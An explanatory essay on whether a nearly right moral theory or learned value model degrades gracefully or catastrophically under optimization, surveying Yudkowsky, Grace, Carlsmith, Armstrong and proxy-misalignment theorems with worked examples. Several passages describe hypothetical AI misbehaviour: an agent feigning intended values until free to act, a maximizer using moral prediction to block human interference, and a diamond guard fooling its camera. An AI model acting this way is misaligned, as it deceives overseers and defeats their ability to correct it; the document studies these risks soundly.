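# Graceful degradation of approximately correct moral theories

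## What it means for a moral theory to be nearly right

Philosophers and AI safety researchers disagree about what happens when a powerful agent shapes the world by a moral theory that is nearly right. One side holds that even a small error would lead to the loss of almost everything of value. This claim, called value fragility, is that slightly different rules for ranking outcomes, when pursued very hard, lead to outcomes of very different value. The other side expects graceful degradation, an engineering term for when a system loses a little performance after a part fails but does not collapse. In ethics, it means that a small error in the theory leads to a small loss of value, and that the loss grows in proportion to the error.

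*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm 2012) describes an unstoppable genie that announces it will return in fifty years, ask for a consistent set of moral principles and enforce them throughout the universe, with no exceptions and no second chance. If people give it hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that only pleasure and pain count, the genie fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each running the most pleasurable experience in a loop. If they ask it to minimize human suffering instead, it painlessly kills everyone. Muehlhauser and Helm attribute these outcomes to the genie's power to reach its goal by methods nobody foresaw and to its literal reading of instructions. The example has some force, since philosophers still defend hedonistic utilitarianism. But a theory that leaves out everything except pleasure and pain is arguably more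 than slightly wrong. It is less clear what the genie would do with a theory that left out or misjudged much less.

### A moral theory as a value function

Measuring how wrong a moral theory is requires putting it in a measurable form, usually a value function, which assigns each possible outcome a number for how good it is. The true values are then the value function by which outcomes are judged in an argument, whatever one thinks makes it the right one. Utilitarianism is easy to convert, since an outcome's value is its total pleasure minus its total pain. Theories of duty judge acts, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a way to convert them too. This technique counts the act itself as part of the outcome and ranks the outcome of each permitted act above the outcomes of the forbidden alternatives. For example, if right action means keeping the Ten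 Commandments, outcomes where the agent keeps them rank above outcomes where the agent breaks one.

Some moral views are hard to translate into a value function. Side constraints, for example, forbid an act even where it would prevent more acts of the same kind. Common sense holds that Abe may not break a promise to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs, yet two broken promises are surely worse than one. Defenders of the technique keep the verdict by letting the ranking differ from person to person, so that Abe ranks breaking his own promise as worse than two other people breaking theirs. But then no single assignment of numbers to outcomes works for everyone, and an agent using one impersonal value function would break the promise. Some philosophers also believe in dilemmas where every available act is wrong. One proposal for these ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, which no assignment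 of numbers can represent.

Assigning numbers to outcomes also makes every pair comparable, while a moral theory may leave some pairs unranked. *The structure of critical sets*, by Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, studies rankings of populations that allow such gaps. *Incommensurability in Population Ethics* (Nebel 2015) calls values incommensurable when they can't be measured on a single cardinal scale, which is a scale where the size of a difference is meaningful. Arguments about small errors need such a scale because they subtract the worth of one outcome from the worth of another. They apply to a theory of duties, or to a theory with gaps, only to the extent that numbers can represent it faithfully.

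In practice nobody has the true values in a form that an agent could optimize, so the agent optimizes a proxy, which is an approximate value function. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe several ways to make one. A designer can write the proxy by hand, as when a coding agent earns a point for each automatic test its software passes. Or the designer can show people pairs of partial histories, record which they choose, fit a neural network that predicts the choices, and infer a value function from the network. A proxy trained on human judgments or text is a learned value model.

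Writing down a moral theory and learning a value model from human judgments lead to different mistakes. Anyone can read a written theory and argue with it, and its mistakes are in its principles, such as leaving out a good or giving one the wrong weight. A learned value model contains no list of principles to inspect. It may match human judgment closely on the kinds of cases people judged and give almost any answer on other kinds.

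### Regret, optimization pressure and Goodhart's law

Regret is the true value of the best available outcome minus the true value of the outcome that maximizes the proxy. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which only happiness and beauty matter, both equally, and each further unit of either uses twice as much of the budget as the unit before. The best available world has about 3.32 units of each, for a total of 6.64. If beauty is hard to measure and the agent maximizes happiness alone as a proxy, it ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, so the regret is about 2.4.

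Whether anyone would notice a loss depends on where the world started. If it started with 3 units of each, the agent has made things worse, but if it started with 2 units of each, the agent has made things slightly better, although the regret is the same. Neth has a separate measure for the comparison with the status quo. The distinction matters because a future could be far better than the present and still achieve only a small fraction of the value that was possible.

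Optimization pressure is a separate variable that describes how far the agent pushes towards the outcomes its proxy ranks highest. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) model it as a number *k* in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. At *k* = 0, the agent leaves the probabilities of outcomes unchanged. As *k* grows, probability becomes concentrated on the outcomes with the highest proxy value. One of their formulas multiplies each outcome's starting probability by e^(*k* × proxy value), then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

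Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once someone makes it the target. In the interview *Toby Ord on the perils of maximising the good that you do*, the philosopher explains it with a swimmer who starts to train seriously. At first fitness, enjoyment and race times all improve together. To get from 80% of possible effort to 100%, the swimmer has to do things that seemed too harmful before, such as neglecting friends, accepting a higher risk of injury and perhaps taking steroids. These improve race times slightly but do a lot of damage elsewhere. Moderate pressure uses up the options that serve both the measure and the goal, leaving only those that improve the measure while harming the goal.

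### Small on average, large somewhere

Graceful degradation means that regret stays below some modest multiple of the error in the proxy, so halving the error halves the most the agent can lose. The definition also requires a way to measure the error. Uniform error is the largest gap between proxy and true values over all possible outcomes, and average error is the gap averaged over some set of typical outcomes. The two can differ widely. Both need a common scale, and in the simplest of their models, Cross and colleagues put 0 at the worst imaginable outcome and 1 at the best.

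| Outcome | Share of typical cases | True value | Proxy value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| B | 39.9% | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.1% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The average error, with each gap weighted by its share, is about 0.017. The uniform error is 1.00, the largest the scale allows. An agent that maximizes this proxy picks C, and the regret is 0.90. Correcting the proxy on C alone, from 1.00 to 0.02, barely changes the average error, which falls from 0.017 to 0.016, but it lowers the uniform error to 0.02. The agent then picks A, and the regret is zero. Someone who checked the two proxies against a few hundred typical cases would probably never encounter C and could not tell them apart. Regret can be at most twice the uniform error, but a small average error does not limit it in this way.

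The faulty proxy also works well at low pressure. Applying the formula from Cross and colleagues to the table gives an expected true value of 0.78 with no pressure. At *k* = 10 it rises to 0.88, because the agent mostly gets A where it used to get B. At *k* = 50, the agent gets C two times in five and the expected value falls to 0.54. At *k* = 100 it is close to zero.

Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two switches, which has four possible settings. Their proxy matches human values on three of the settings but gives the highest score to the fourth, in which two trains collide. One wrong setting in four is easy to find. But each added switch doubles the number of settings, so with twenty switches the wrong one would be one in about a million.

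Whether an error is small also depends on what it is compared with. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy is correct in every state but one. That state is a stepping stone to the real goal, and the proxy gives it a twentieth of the goal's value. Pursuing the goal commits the agent to a very long time in an ordinary state, so the agent gets the best long-run average score by staying on the stepping stone forever. The error is small compared with the goal's value, but the comparison that matters here is with the average score the agent could get, and by that measure the error is not small.

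### Three senses of "nearly right"

People sometimes mean different things when they call a moral theory nearly right, and an argument that switches between these meanings can go wrong.

Similarity in stated principles is the easiest kind of closeness to see and probably the least informative. *Formalizing the fragility of values* gives the extreme case, in which putting a minus sign in front of a value function is about the smallest change one can make to its description but produces the worst possible outcome. The same text adds that small changes usually have small effects. Theories with quite different principles can also agree on every act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a utilitarian with a theologian who believes that God wills the greatest happiness. They approve of exactly the same things, and would disagree only if the theologian came to believe that God wills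 something else.

Moral philosophers usually test whether a theory's verdicts on familiar cases are close to the judgments they already trust. Training a value model on human choices does something similar. Success is evidence that the average error is low across the cases people happened to think of. Ord mentions the choice of whether to kill a million people to save a million and one. Utilitarianism may favour the killing by a margin of one life, and Ord takes every other theory to condemn it. Two theories could agree about promises, theft and charity for a lifetime and still disagree about a case like that, and a very powerful agent might well meet such cases or create them.

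A theory can be nearly right in the sense that the outcomes it leads an agent to choose are nearly as good as the best available, which means its regret is low. Regret depends on the agent's circumstances as much as on the theory. In the table above, the faulty proxy has no regret as long as C stays out of reach. Regret can also be low when the theory is plainly mistaken. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a hypothetical system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Strictly speaking, the system has the wrong values, but that alone is no reason to expect it to disempower humanity. A defender of value fragility would ask whether the system's other values are slightly wrong too.

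### Knowing the right values and being moved by them

Regret depends on the value function an agent acts on, which may differ from the one it knows to be right. Muehlhauser and Helm stress that a machine's ability to achieve its goals does not make it open to moral argument. A machine built to maximize paperclips might predict better than any philosopher which of its plans people would condemn, and use that prediction only to keep them from interfering. People show a milder form of this gap whenever they do what they believe is wrong. An ethics exam, however hard, tests moral knowledge, so its results bear on regret only if that knowledge also governs the agent's choices.

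Conversely, an agent may care about doing what is right but have a mistaken theory of what that is. When it discovers the mistake, it has a reason to change the theory. An agent that cares only about what the mistaken theory recommends has no such reason, even if it can follow the proof that the theory is wrong.

The two sides disagree on four main questions. The first is whether the error in a plausible proxy is small everywhere or only in the cases people thought to check. The second is whether many possible futures are nearly as good as the best one, so that an agent can miss the best and still reach a good outcome, or very few are. The third is how accurately language models have learned human values, and whether they remain accurate when an agent strongly optimizes the learned model. The fourth is whether reflection and outside correction will reduce the error in a slightly wrong theory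 over time or increase it.

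## The view that small errors destroy most of the value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, made the best-known case for value fragility in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless whatever shapes it has inherited human morals reliably and in detail. He would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures and projects nobody alive today could understand. But he thinks such a galaxy will exist only if something that values it sets out to create it, and that most possible goals would lead to a dull future.

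Yudkowsky's examples each take a mind with nearly all of human values and remove one. A mind without boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over, finds the best experience it can and replays it forever. Another mind knows which feelings people enjoy most but not that those feelings should be about something real, so it feels as if it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A mind that places no value on conscious experience makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this last case is possible. He claims that there is more than one value whose loss alone would destroy most of the value, but not that this is true of every value.

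In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky singles out sympathy, boredom and consciousness, and says that losing any one of them would destroy most of the future's expected value. He adds that humans might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these few values. This seems to narrow the claim, because if so much depends on a few values, a theory that includes them might get much else wrong and lose only a modest amount of value.

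Yudkowsky rejects the objection that a very intelligent machine would notice that endless repetition is pointless, arguing that human boredom is a quirk of evolution. Most goal-directed agents would explore only as much as helped them find a good option, then repeat it indefinitely. Such an agent would not correct this behavior, because it is not a mistake by the agent's own values. Once the agent controlled the future, no one who wanted to restore the missing value would have the power to do so.

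Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* distinguishes the fragility of human values from their complexity, which people often confuse. Complexity means that no short rule captures what people care about, while fragility means that even a nearly complete description may fail. If an exact description of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes, an AI with 950 of them might achieve 0% of the value instead of 95%, because the missing bytes might be the ones that require somebody to be conscious.

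Yudkowsky also explains why everyday experience is a poor guide here. A little more freedom usually makes people a little happier, so an agent that cares only about happiness may well promote freedom while its power and options are limited. With much more power, it would have better means available, such as manufacturing brains fixed at maximum happiness, and would no longer have a reason to promote freedom.

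Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares return to the boredom example in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think that barely missing the target when giving an AI its values would probably be catastrophic. But they don't expect anyone to end up with a machine that has every human value except a taste for novelty, because engineers who could get that close could almost certainly also stop it from acting until they had finished. They also deny that the values have to be perfect, since in principle an AI could aim at whatever people are trying to achieve instead of following a fixed list.

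### Why the best outcome by one standard might be random by another

The examples show at most that some small errors would be disastrous, and the AI researcher Katja Grace has replied that they are unusual errors to pick. The claim that small errors generally destroy most of the value needs a broader argument. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tries to reconstruct one in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), using "extremal Goodhart", a version of Goodhart's law about extreme cases.

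The argument begins with a proxy value function that mostly agrees with the true one about familiar outcomes. A powerful optimizer searches a far larger space, most of it unlike anything familiar, and selects the outcome with the highest proxy value. If the two functions are uncorrelated across the unfamiliar outcomes, a very high proxy value there carries no information about true value, and the best estimate of true value is the average over the whole space. Most arrangements of matter and energy are worthless by human standards, so the expected result is close to worthless.

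Carlsmith illustrates this with a passage by the blogger Scott Alexander, who observes that moral systems agree about ordinary cases because people built them to fit those cases. Utilitarians, religious believers and followers of strict moral rules all approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor. Alexander suggests that utilitarianism, taken to extremes, would lead to a universe filled with rats on heroin, while religious morality would lead to everyone singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He compares the systems to train lines that share a track through the city and then split towards opposite ends of the map.

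Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight, and thinks it needs a much fuller account of when and why the correlation fails. The weak step is inferring that the correlation disappears at the extremes because it weakens there. If a high proxy value is still even modest evidence of true value at the extremes, the selected outcome should be better than a random one, possibly much better, depending on how common extreme errors are.

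The argument also sets no minimum size for the differences between value functions that matter, so it applies to differences between people. Carlsmith has friends who would accept a future of experience machines, or of one perfect experience repeated forever. By Yudkowsky's standard, their ideal future is worthless. Classical and negative utilitarians think alike in many ways, but classical utilitarians would fill the universe with as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to eliminate suffering and would be content to leave it empty. Even classical utilitarians might disagree about which experience is best. Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that people should distrust their own future selves, since reading a book might change their values slightly.

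Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and thinks many people would do far better with the universe than a machine that makes paperclips. One way to avoid the conclusion is to suppose that human values converge on reflection, but he regards this as a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has defended properly. If the argument fails for some other reason when applied to differences between people's values, that reason might also apply to an AI whose values are slightly wrong.

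### Why omitted values fall to their minimum

A more specific argument concerns values that the proxy leaves out altogether. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) argues that when a system optimizes a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often set the rest to extreme values. The result may be very bad if people care about one of those variables. For example, a driverless car whose only objective is to reach the airport quickly may accelerate harder than its passengers can bear, because gentler acceleration would take longer and the objective gives no weight to comfort.

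Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) prove a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Their model describes the world as a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about, such as happiness or beauty. More of any feature is better. Resources are limited, and more of any feature uses more of them, so past some point an agent can increase one feature only by reducing another. Each feature has a lowest possible value. The proxy increases with each feature it includes, but it omits at least one.

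The theorem is that if the agent settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its lower bound in that state. To see why, suppose some omitted feature were still above its lower bound. The agent could reduce it slightly without changing the proxy value, then spend the freed resources on a feature the proxy includes, which would raise the proxy value. So the original state didn't maximize the proxy, and the agent wouldn't have settled there.

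Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but their proxy includes only the first two. True value rises at first, levels off and then falls, whichever two features the proxy includes. Resources are limited so that the squares of the four features add up to at most 100. If none of them can fall below zero, the highest total is 20, with 5 of each. An agent that maximizes the sum of revenue and engagement ends with about 7 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.

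The happiness and beauty example from Neth works in the same way. If *x* is happiness and *y* is beauty, true value is *x* + *y* and the resource limit is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. Starting from the best world, with about 3.32 units of each, an agent that cares only about happiness can give up one unit of beauty for 0.59 units of happiness. Giving up the next unit gains 0.22, and the one after that 0.10. Although the gains shrink, the agent keeps trading because it places no value on beauty, until *y* reaches zero and *x* reaches about 4.25.

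In both examples, an agent that ignores half of what matters still achieves roughly two thirds of the available value, which is a serious loss but far from Yudkowsky's "almost nothing". The theorem determines where the omitted features end up, but how much value that destroys depends on further assumptions. One such assumption is that values multiply instead of adding up, so that a single zero makes the total zero. Yudkowsky's consciousness example seems to rely on something like this, since he assigns no value to discoveries that nobody experiences.

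### How bad the result is

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get large losses in a different way, by letting the lower bounds be very low. In the example above, suppose that beauty can go down to −10, meaning extreme ugliness. The agent then reduces beauty to −10 to gain another 0.07 units of happiness, and the total falls from 4.25 to about −5.7. With a bound of −100, the total would be about −96. Their second theorem states that for any level of value, however low, there is a lower bound for an omitted feature that guarantees an outcome at or below that level.

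The theorem requires compactness, which loosely means that changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible to achieve or undesirable. Under this condition, if the bounds are low enough, the loss occurs regardless of which features are included or which optimization method is used.

Neth has two objections to this result. The first is that the bounds may not be low enough. The happiness and beauty example satisfies compactness, but if the world starts with 2 units of each, maximizing happiness alone still improves it, because beauty can't fall below zero. The theorem doesn't distinguish this case from one where the world starts with 3 units of each and gets worse.

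His second objection is that compactness excludes every value function with a floor. With a floor, every achievable state is at least that good, however far one feature falls. Neth shows this by replacing *x* + *y* with 1/(1 + e^−(*x*+*y*)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The new function ranks all worlds in the same order, so the best world and the agent's choice stay the same, but compactness no longer holds. An account of why proxies fail shouldn't depend on there being no limit to how bad things can get.

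The new function also changes the apparent size of the loss. On the original scale, the agent loses 36% of the best total. On the new scale, the best world scores 0.999 and the agent's choice scores 0.986, a loss of little more than 1%. Whether the agent has lost much of the possible value depends on how quickly value grows as the goods increase, and the ranking of worlds doesn't determine that rate.

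Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness. One, Minimal Balance, requires that in every best achievable world, at least one omitted feature is above its lower bound. The first theorem then implies that maximizing the proxy never leads to a best world, so regret is always greater than zero. He motivates the condition by imagining the features as parties bargaining over a fixed budget. A proxy represents only some of the parties, and a good agreement would not leave all the others with nothing.

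Actual Balance is a stronger condition. It requires that some omitted feature is above its lower bound today, and that every achievable world with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the present one. When the condition holds, maximizing the proxy eventually makes the world worse than it was at the start. Neth gives the example of an academic department that maximizes its number of publications. Publishing slightly less significant papers might be worthwhile if the department can then publish many more, but no number of papers is enough if none of them has any significance. In the happiness and beauty example, the condition holds if the world starts with 3 of each and fails if it starts with 2 of each.

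These conditions are easier to accept than compactness, and they explain the two cases that the earlier theorem does not distinguish. But both depend only on how worlds rank, and Minimal Balance depends only on which worlds are best, so neither can show that a loss is large. Actual Balance is also less likely to hold for an agent that greatly expands the available resources. If the budget in the example grew from 20 to anything above 65, maximizing happiness alone would be better than the starting point of 3 units of each. The agent would then improve on the present while falling well short of the best it could do.

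All of these results concern the end of the process, and Neth acknowledges that they don't show how soon the losses occur. The results also assume that the agent is free to use up the features its proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent has to keep those features at their starting levels, and its proxy is correct about everything else, every gain measured by the proxy is a real gain. They expect this to be difficult in practice, because the agent would have to preserve many features that nobody has listed for it.

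### Values that are included but misweighted

The case for fragility is strongest for values that a theory leaves out, but a nearly right theory might include every value and weigh some of them slightly wrongly. Neth mentions proxies of this kind and sets them aside. The proof of the first theorem doesn't cover them, because it relies on the agent being able to reduce a feature without lowering its score. If the proxy gives the feature any weight, reducing it lowers the score.

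The happiness and beauty example shows how much difference this makes. The true weights are equal, and the table gives the outcome of maximizing proxies with other weights under the same limit.

| Proxy weights (happiness : beauty) | Happiness | Beauty | True value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 | 0 |
| 60 : 40 | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 | 0.06 |
| 75 : 25 | 3.91 | 2.32 | 6.23 | 0.42 |
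| 90 : 10 | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 | 1.47 |
| 95 : 5 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 2.40 |
| 100 : 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 2.40 |

A moderate error in the weights reduces the value by less than 1%, but a very large error has the same effect as leaving beauty out, because at weights of 95 to 5 the agent already reduces beauty to zero.

Suppose that true value is a weighted sum of goods that can't go below zero, and that an agent maximizes a proxy whose weights are all within 10% of the correct ones. The proxy never misstates the value of a world by more than 10%, so the agent achieves at least 0.9/1.1, or about 82%, of the best available value. Omitting a good is a 100% error in its weight, which reduces the guarantee to zero.

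Defenders of fragility can reply that this assumes the proxy measures each good correctly. Yudkowsky imagines explaining worthwhile happiness to an AI. It first suggests a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person in a simulated world. Each proposal meets the conditions stated so far but violates one that nobody had thought to state. An AI with the second definition could give happiness exactly the right weight and still produce a terrible future. Its list of values could be complete, but leaving a condition out of the definition of one value can have the same effect as omitting a feature.

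Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about an AI that cares a little about free people getting what they want. It might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wishes for the end of humanity, or it might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes. They contrast an AI that has only partly acquired human values with one that has all of them but gives them little weight. The second AI could still act on those values once it had satisfied its other wants. They would still consider it a tragedy for humanity to receive only a billionth of the universe, but this would at least leave people something they wanted, which an AI that gave great weight to the wrong idea of happiness might not do.

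## The view that small errors cost only a little

The main reply to Yudkowsky, from Grace (2022) in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, is that each of his examples reduces one component of a value function to zero. She finds "fragile" a weird word for this, because such examples imply little about smaller changes. A mind with no boredom might replay one experience forever, but a mind that gets bored slightly too slowly might just take longer to move on to something new.

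Grace compares values to faces. Faces could be called fragile in the same sense as values, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical human face. But children leave out the nose when they draw from memory, much as adults leave out boredom when they write down human values from memory. Neural networks learn faces from large numbers of photographs and make different mistakes. Grace looked at computer-generated portraits on thispersondoesnotexist.com and found almost none with anything blatantly wrong. The worst she remembers was a face made of neon green goo. She suspects that writing values down by hand seemed closer to the plan in 2009, and that people kept the conclusion that values are fragile after deep learning had changed the method.

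The way networks are trained gives this view some support. Training adjusts a network to reduce its mistakes across all the examples, and a missing nose would be a mistake in nearly every example, so training would remove that error early. The errors that last are either slight or confined to cases the examples rarely cover. Even a written description might be much better than Yudkowsky's examples suggest if a hundred people spent a hundred years looking for gaps in it, instead of one writer spending an hour.

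Slight errors may also do less harm than their size suggests. Value often changes very little near the best outcome, so an agent that narrowly misses it loses almost nothing. In the happiness and beauty example, moving the proxy's weights from 60:40 to 55:45 halves the error but cuts the regret to about a quarter, from 0.06 to 0.015. This is better than graceful degradation requires, but it assumes that the proxy's best outcome is close to the true one. If the proxy badly overrates a distant outcome, like the train collision in the railway example, the agent can end up far from the best outcome.

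### How close is close enough

Grace also argues that human values cover a region, rather than a single point that an AI must hit exactly. People would probably still disagree somewhat after any amount of reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on arbitrary details of their reflection. If an AI's values fell inside this region, Grace argues, a future shaped by the AI should be no worse in expectation than one shaped by other people. There is also a larger region of values that incentives can keep in line with typical human ones. Particularly evil people, for instance, mostly avoid doing anything too objectionable because it isn't in their interest. Grace expects this larger region to shrink as agents become more capable.

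On this view, whether an imperfectly aligned AI leads to disaster depends on the distance between its values and human ones, which Grace calls *d*, and on how large *d* can be before the result is unacceptable. Showing that nobody can align an AI perfectly is therefore not enough to predict disaster. Grace knows of two things that increase *d*. A finite number of examples leaves some mismatch between the learned function and the true one, though more data reduces it. Training might also accidentally produce an agent with its own goals that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended values until it is free to act, in which case *d* could be almost anything. If training avoids this, Grace thinks *d* could plausibly be very small. People seem to learn their values partly from examples too, so the errors might be about as large as the differences between people, and engineers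 could probably make the training more accurate than human learning.

As further but minor evidence, Grace says she can't describe a slight difference in values that would both survive a lot of training and be catastrophic. She doubts it would be a moral disaster if an AI had a slightly different concept of justice, or valued satisfaction a bit too much relative to joy. A seemingly more worrying candidate is an AI that sees how often people fail to act, concludes that they want things to stay roughly as they are, and crushes any attempt at improvement. More data of the same kind wouldn't correct this error, because it would include the same inaction.

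The comparison with other humans sets a lower standard than low regret does. Grace acknowledges that a person could still lose a great deal if their values would lead to a much better future than another human's and they had otherwise expected to control some of that future. Carlsmith's version of the fragility argument implies that different humans' values would lead to futures that differ this much. So Grace's argument should reassure people who would be content to see other humans shape the future, which is probably most people, but it doesn't give them a reason to be content with that.

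The overall distance between two sets of values also doesn't show which questions they differ on. People often disagree about how much equality matters, but hardly ever about whether a recording of laughter is itself happy. An AI's values could be as close to a person's as their neighbour's are, yet differ on a question where almost all humans agree. *Are Values Robust?* offers a more optimistic hypothesis, that a broad "basin of attraction" surrounds a privileged set of human values. An agent that started nearby would then tend to move closer, though this depends on how well correction works over time.

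In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply to Grace point by point, arguing that existing work already addresses her objections or that they disappear if the case for risk is stated slightly differently. They also argue that current alignment techniques probably won't prevent a catastrophe. At least one version of the case for risk doesn't depend on small errors being disastrous. If training can produce an agent that only pretends to share human values, the agent's error may be large from the start.

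### A short edit can be a large error

In *On the fragility of values*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong suggests a way to reconcile the two sides. He imagines a utility function U that equals the lowest of a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy, so a world is only as good as its worst component. V is the same function with autonomy left out by mistake. An agent that maximizes V does nothing to raise autonomy above zero, so U is probably zero too. The two definitions differ by one item in a hundred, but Armstrong points out that U and V are very different functions, because a world without autonomy can score very high on V and still score zero on U.

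Suppose, for example, that the agent has 100 units of resources, and each unit raises one component by one. U reaches its maximum of 1 when every component gets one unit. The agent that maximizes V gives nothing to autonomy and about 1.01 units to each of the other 99 components, which makes V about 1.01 and U 0. The gap between the two functions is larger than the highest value U can reach, so V is not close to U in the sense of uniform error.

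Armstrong then considers an error that really is small. He adds to U any function W whose values stay between 0 and 1. An agent that maximizes U + W loses at most one unit of U, because W differs by at most one between any two outcomes. If one unit is small on the scale of U, the world is still good. Armstrong concludes that values are fragile while someone is trying to define them but reasonably robust once they are fully spelled out as a utility function.

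This explains why Yudkowsky's examples are so bad without implying that every small error is that bad. It doesn't establish that a learned value model has an error like W, though Grace's point about noses gives some reason to hope so. But learning can also leave a value out. If autonomy and happiness always rise and fall together in the training examples, a model that ignores autonomy fits the examples as well as one that includes it. This problem doesn't arise for noses in photographs, because almost every picture of a face shows one.

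A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests that leaving autonomy out of an AI's values might be harmless. People may want autonomy mainly as a means to other things, so an AI pursuing those things would provide it anyway. The modern world, for example, produces a lot of carbon dioxide although nobody is trying to maximize it. Armstrong answers that most things don't arise as by-products, and that industry mass-produces only a few of the possible molecules. Yudkowsky's point about freedom also applies, because an agent provides something as a means only until it finds a better one.

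Another commenter objects to defining U as a minimum. An AI might know thousands of ways to multiply almost every component by a thousand, but have to reject them all because each would reduce the lowest component by 0.001%. Few people would want that, so this definition probably exaggerates the loss from a single omission. Suppose instead that the value of a world is the sum of the square roots of its components, so that each further unit of anything adds a little less. With the same 100 units of resources, the best world scores 100. An agent that forgets autonomy divides everything among the other 99 components and scores about 99.5, so it loses about half a percent of the value, where under the minimum it lost all of it.

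### Phone numbers and phone books

Yudkowsky compares an incomplete set of values to a phone number. Dialing nine of ten digits correctly doesn't connect the caller to someone 90% similar to the friend they meant to call. A possible reply is that values are more like the entries in a phone book. If one entry is wrong, one call goes to the wrong person, but the other numbers still work.

Yudkowsky's own account of complexity gives this reply some support. He thinks truth-finding has a common core, so an AI that gets correct answers on many different problems should also get them on unfamiliar ones. He thinks human values have no such core, only many independent "gears", so an AI that learned to do good things on problems A, B and C might do the wrong thing on a very different problem D. But if the gears are independent, a mistake about D also leaves what the AI learned about A, B and C intact.

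Suppose an AI learns a hundred equally important values and has a 99% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. It has about a 37% chance of getting them all right. If one mistake ruins everything, like a wrong digit in a phone number, the AI achieves about 37% of the possible value on average. If each mistake loses only its own share of the value, like a wrong entry in a phone book, it achieves 99% on average. The same accuracy can therefore lose most of the value or very little of it, depending on how values combine.

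The phone book comparison seems right for values that contribute separately, such as music and friendship, but it fits consciousness badly. Music and friendship may both be worthless if nobody experiences them, so an AI's mistake about consciousness would be like a mistake in every entry. Boredom may be similar, since it affects how much every repeated experience is worth.

For an agent with limited resources, a wrong entry can do more harm than a blank one, contrary to what the comparison suggests. In the square root example, suppose the proxy includes autonomy but gives it ten times the correct weight. The agent spends half of its resources on autonomy, and the score falls from 100 to about 77. At a hundred times the correct weight, it falls to about 20. Leaving autonomy out lowered the score by only half a point, so overrating a single value can do much more harm than omitting it. An entry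 that is wrong about suffering could do even more harm, since suffering can make a world worse than an empty one.

### The face with the highest score

Critics of the face analogy say it compares the wrong things. A face generator produces typical faces, whereas an agent that optimizes a value model looks for whatever gets the highest score. The portraits that impressed Grace came from two networks trained against each other: a generator, which makes images, and a discriminator, which is trained to tell them apart from real photographs. A value model is more like the discriminator, because both score what they are given. If engineers stop training the discriminator and keep training the generator against it, the generator eventually exploits a flaw and makes images that the discriminator accepts but that people can easily see are wrong. The critics expect that the image with the highest possible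 face score wouldn't look human.

Grace's defenders reply that nobody generates faces this way. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and setting them all to zero, the middle of their range, produces an ordinary human face. Newer image generators, called diffusion models, start from noise and refine it step by step. They can combine a learned model of realistic images with a classifier that steers towards the requested content. An agent might plan similarly, steering towards good futures while staying among realistic ones. Defenders add that people don't seek extreme scores either. The person who most strongly triggered someone's sense of a potential friend might be a very strange friend to have.

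The critics answer that people want more than typical results from a powerful agent. Someone who wants a very good essay has little use for the most probable one, which might be a single word. Steered image generators stay realistic by accepting a lower score to keep their images typical. The loss is small for faces, because the training pictures include many of them, but a model trained only on pictures without faces would probably have trouble making a good one. The best futures may also be unlike anything in the training data. An agent that stays close to familiar outcomes may never reach them, and one that goes further relies on its value model where that model is least reliable.

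This reply doesn't refute Grace's claim about what networks learn. A generator that reliably includes noses has learned something about faces that Yudkowsky's forgetful author never wrote down. But the defence of the analogy depends on the system not searching for the highest score, so it supports graceful degradation only for agents that don't search for it either.

People are also much better at checking faces than at checking plans. Almost anyone can spot a bad picture of a face, but nobody can reliably predict how a plan for an economy will turn out. If people train an AI by approving or rejecting its proposals, they reward proposals that look good to them. An AI guarding a diamond might earn approval by keeping the diamond safe or by placing a picture of it in front of the camera. A value model could match human verdicts as closely as the generator matches human faces and still have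 learned what persuades people instead of what benefits them. The main difficulty would then be the unreliability of the judgments used to train the model, rather than the complexity of human values, since networks often learn complicated things.

Some critics accept that a model that could recognize valuable worlds as well as today's systems generate images of faces would be a major achievement. They add that engineers got face generators to this standard partly by releasing them, seeing what went wrong and fixing it. Users who get a malformed face can reload the page, but an agent with great power might make a mistake that nobody can reverse.

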